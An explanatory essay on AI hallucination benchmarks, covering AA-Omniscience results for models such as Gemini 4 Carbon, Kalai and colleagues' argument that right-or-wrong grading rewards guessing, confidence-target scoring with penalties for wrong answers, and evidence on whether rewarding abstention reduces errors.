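More knowledge alone probably can't explain the result. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, Google's earlier model, had an index of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's 39%, so it got about 53% of the questions right and 40% wrong. On a harder version of the test, Carbon got only about six points more right, but it got only about 5% wrong. Google evidently changed how often the model answers when it is unsure, and the model had enough information about its own uncertainty to do this without losing many right answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also lists lower hallucination as one of the main reasons for that model's gains.

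The claim that no model combines high coverage with few errors now looks too strong on AA-Omniscience, though it may still hold elsewhere. Yona and colleagues used results from before Gemini 4, and SimpleQA Verified has different questions, so the most direct check would be to compare Carbon with the older models on that test. AA-Omniscience also includes an explicit instruction to hold back, which most users don't give.

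Models may also score well because they have been trained on similar questions. In 2025, Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions to help developers make their models more reliable (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). There is little sign that models memorised the answers. Across 86 models, the index averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the correlation between the two was 0.991. But training a model to decline questions of this type would raise its scores on both sets, and we couldn't tell from those scores whether it had also become more careful in ordinary conversations.

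Carbon is still far from the ideal. It failed to give a fully correct answer to about 41% of the questions, and nobody outside Google can tell from these scores how many of the correct answers it had stored. The leading Claude and GPT models give more right answers than Carbon but also several times as many wrong ones.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If a test counts only right answers, guessing scores better on average than declining to answer, even when the guess is very unlikely to be right, as with a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues state the general result that declining is never a model's best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

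"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that a major reason false answers survive post-training is that most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests it examined, including GPQA for science questions and SWE-bench for software repairs, grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

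Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few hallucination tests will help much, because more cautious models will still lose points on all the other tests. Search tools don't remove the problem either, because the grading still rewards a guess when a search fails to find the answer.

Their remedy is to put a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is:

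p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score from answering is zero when p, the model's chance of being right, equals the target t. It is positive above t and negative below it. At a target of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, by answering. With a 70% chance, it loses an average of 0.2 points, so it should decline to answer.

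Some human exams have used similar penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Earlier hallucination tests have also penalised wrong answers, but most did not tell the model how large the penalty was. Kalai and colleagues think the instructions have to state the penalty, because otherwise testers can keep arguing about how cautious a model should be.

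AA-Omniscience illustrates the difficulty. Its index subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a target of 50%. The prompt asks for confidence but doesn't give that number. If a model takes "confident" to mean 90% sure, it will decline many questions that the index would reward it for answering. The choice of penalty also changes which model looks best:

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
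|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 68 | 65 | 59 |
| 50% | 1 | 46 | 48 | 54 |
| 75% | 3 | 2 | 13 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | −130 | −91 | 18 |

These scores apply each penalty to the October results. The order of the three models reverses between the first row and the second. At a target of 90%, a model that declined every question would beat both Claude models by a wide margin. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because nobody told them about the larger penalties and they might have declined more often otherwise.

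Kalai and colleagues call a model's ability to adjust its answers to a stated confidence target "behavioural calibration". A tester can check it by asking the same questions with several targets and comparing the right and wrong answers at each one. A model that answers just as often at 90% as at 50% either isn't using its uncertainty or can't distinguish between those levels. The model doesn't have to state a probability, which can sound odd in conversation.

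*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes adding confidence targets to established tests, including programming tests, rather than leaving them to specialised hallucination tests. The Intelligence Index is a small step in this direction, since a third of the weight it gives AA-Omniscience is based on the hallucination rate.

### Does rewarding abstention work?

Rewards can change whether a model guesses. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, a small model learned to decline unfamiliar questions once it no longer lost points for answering "I don't know". It is harder to determine how many right answers a large model would lose through the same training.

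OpenAI's results suggest that the loss in accuracy can be small. On SimpleQA, the hallucination rate, calculated as in AA-Omniscience, fell from about 99% for o4-mini to 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, while the newer model got only two fewer questions right per 100. Much stronger models showed a similar change in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at max effort, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was four points higher.

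If the older model's accuracy was 60%, for example, it got 37% of the questions wrong, while the newer one got 64% right and about 18% wrong. Wrong answers would fall by roughly half from any similar starting point. Artificial Analysis changed the questions between the two results, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% in November doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have since become less careful.

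These comparisons can't isolate the effect of rewarding abstention, since the models differ in much more than how often they decline to answer. GPT-6 Astra may know more than GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, greater caution could have lowered its accuracy by several points, and the new knowledge would have hidden the drop. The scores also don't show what rewards OpenAI used in training.

A better experiment would train several copies of one pretrained model with different penalties for wrong answers, keeping everything else the same. Researchers would then count how many right answers each copy lost for every wrong answer it avoided, on topics that hadn't appeared in that training. They would also need to report results separately for obscure subjects and for less familiar details of famous ones, because Cheang and colleagues' refusal training hardly worked on errors that drew on real associations.
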